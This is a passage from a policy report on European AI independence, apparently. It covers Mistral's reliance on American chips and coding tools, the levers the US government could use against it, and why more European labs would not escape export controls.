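| Suspending access to American models | Its own models and computers | American coding tools that speed up its research |
| Stopping chip exports | The chips it already has | Newer chips and room to grow |
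| Tariffs or less intelligence sharing | Its technology | Possibly its government's support |

Leicht thinks coding tools matter because AI agents already do much of the work in frontier laboratories. A European team without them would develop its models more slowly and fall further behind each month.

Mistral can decide what to train and release even though it uses American chips, and having foreign shareholders or an American cloud customer does not by itself change that. But the US government could limit how large Mistral's next model is. Calling a company "independent" therefore means that it makes its own decisions today, not that it could carry on without American suppliers.

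No frontier developer is fully independent. American companies rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and in June Anthropic could not decide who used its models. The Bennett School (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a more practical standard for sovereign AI, namely whether a country can influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. European developers are still in a weaker position than American ones, because a foreign government controls their chip supply.

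Having more developers would not protect Europe from American export controls. One export order would affect Mistral, Domyn and any SPRIND winner that used American chips. Buying from both AMD and Nvidia would not help, because the US government regulates both. A laboratory that needed far fewer chips, or could use ones designed outside the United States, would do more for Europe's independence than another laboratory that relied on Nvidia chips.
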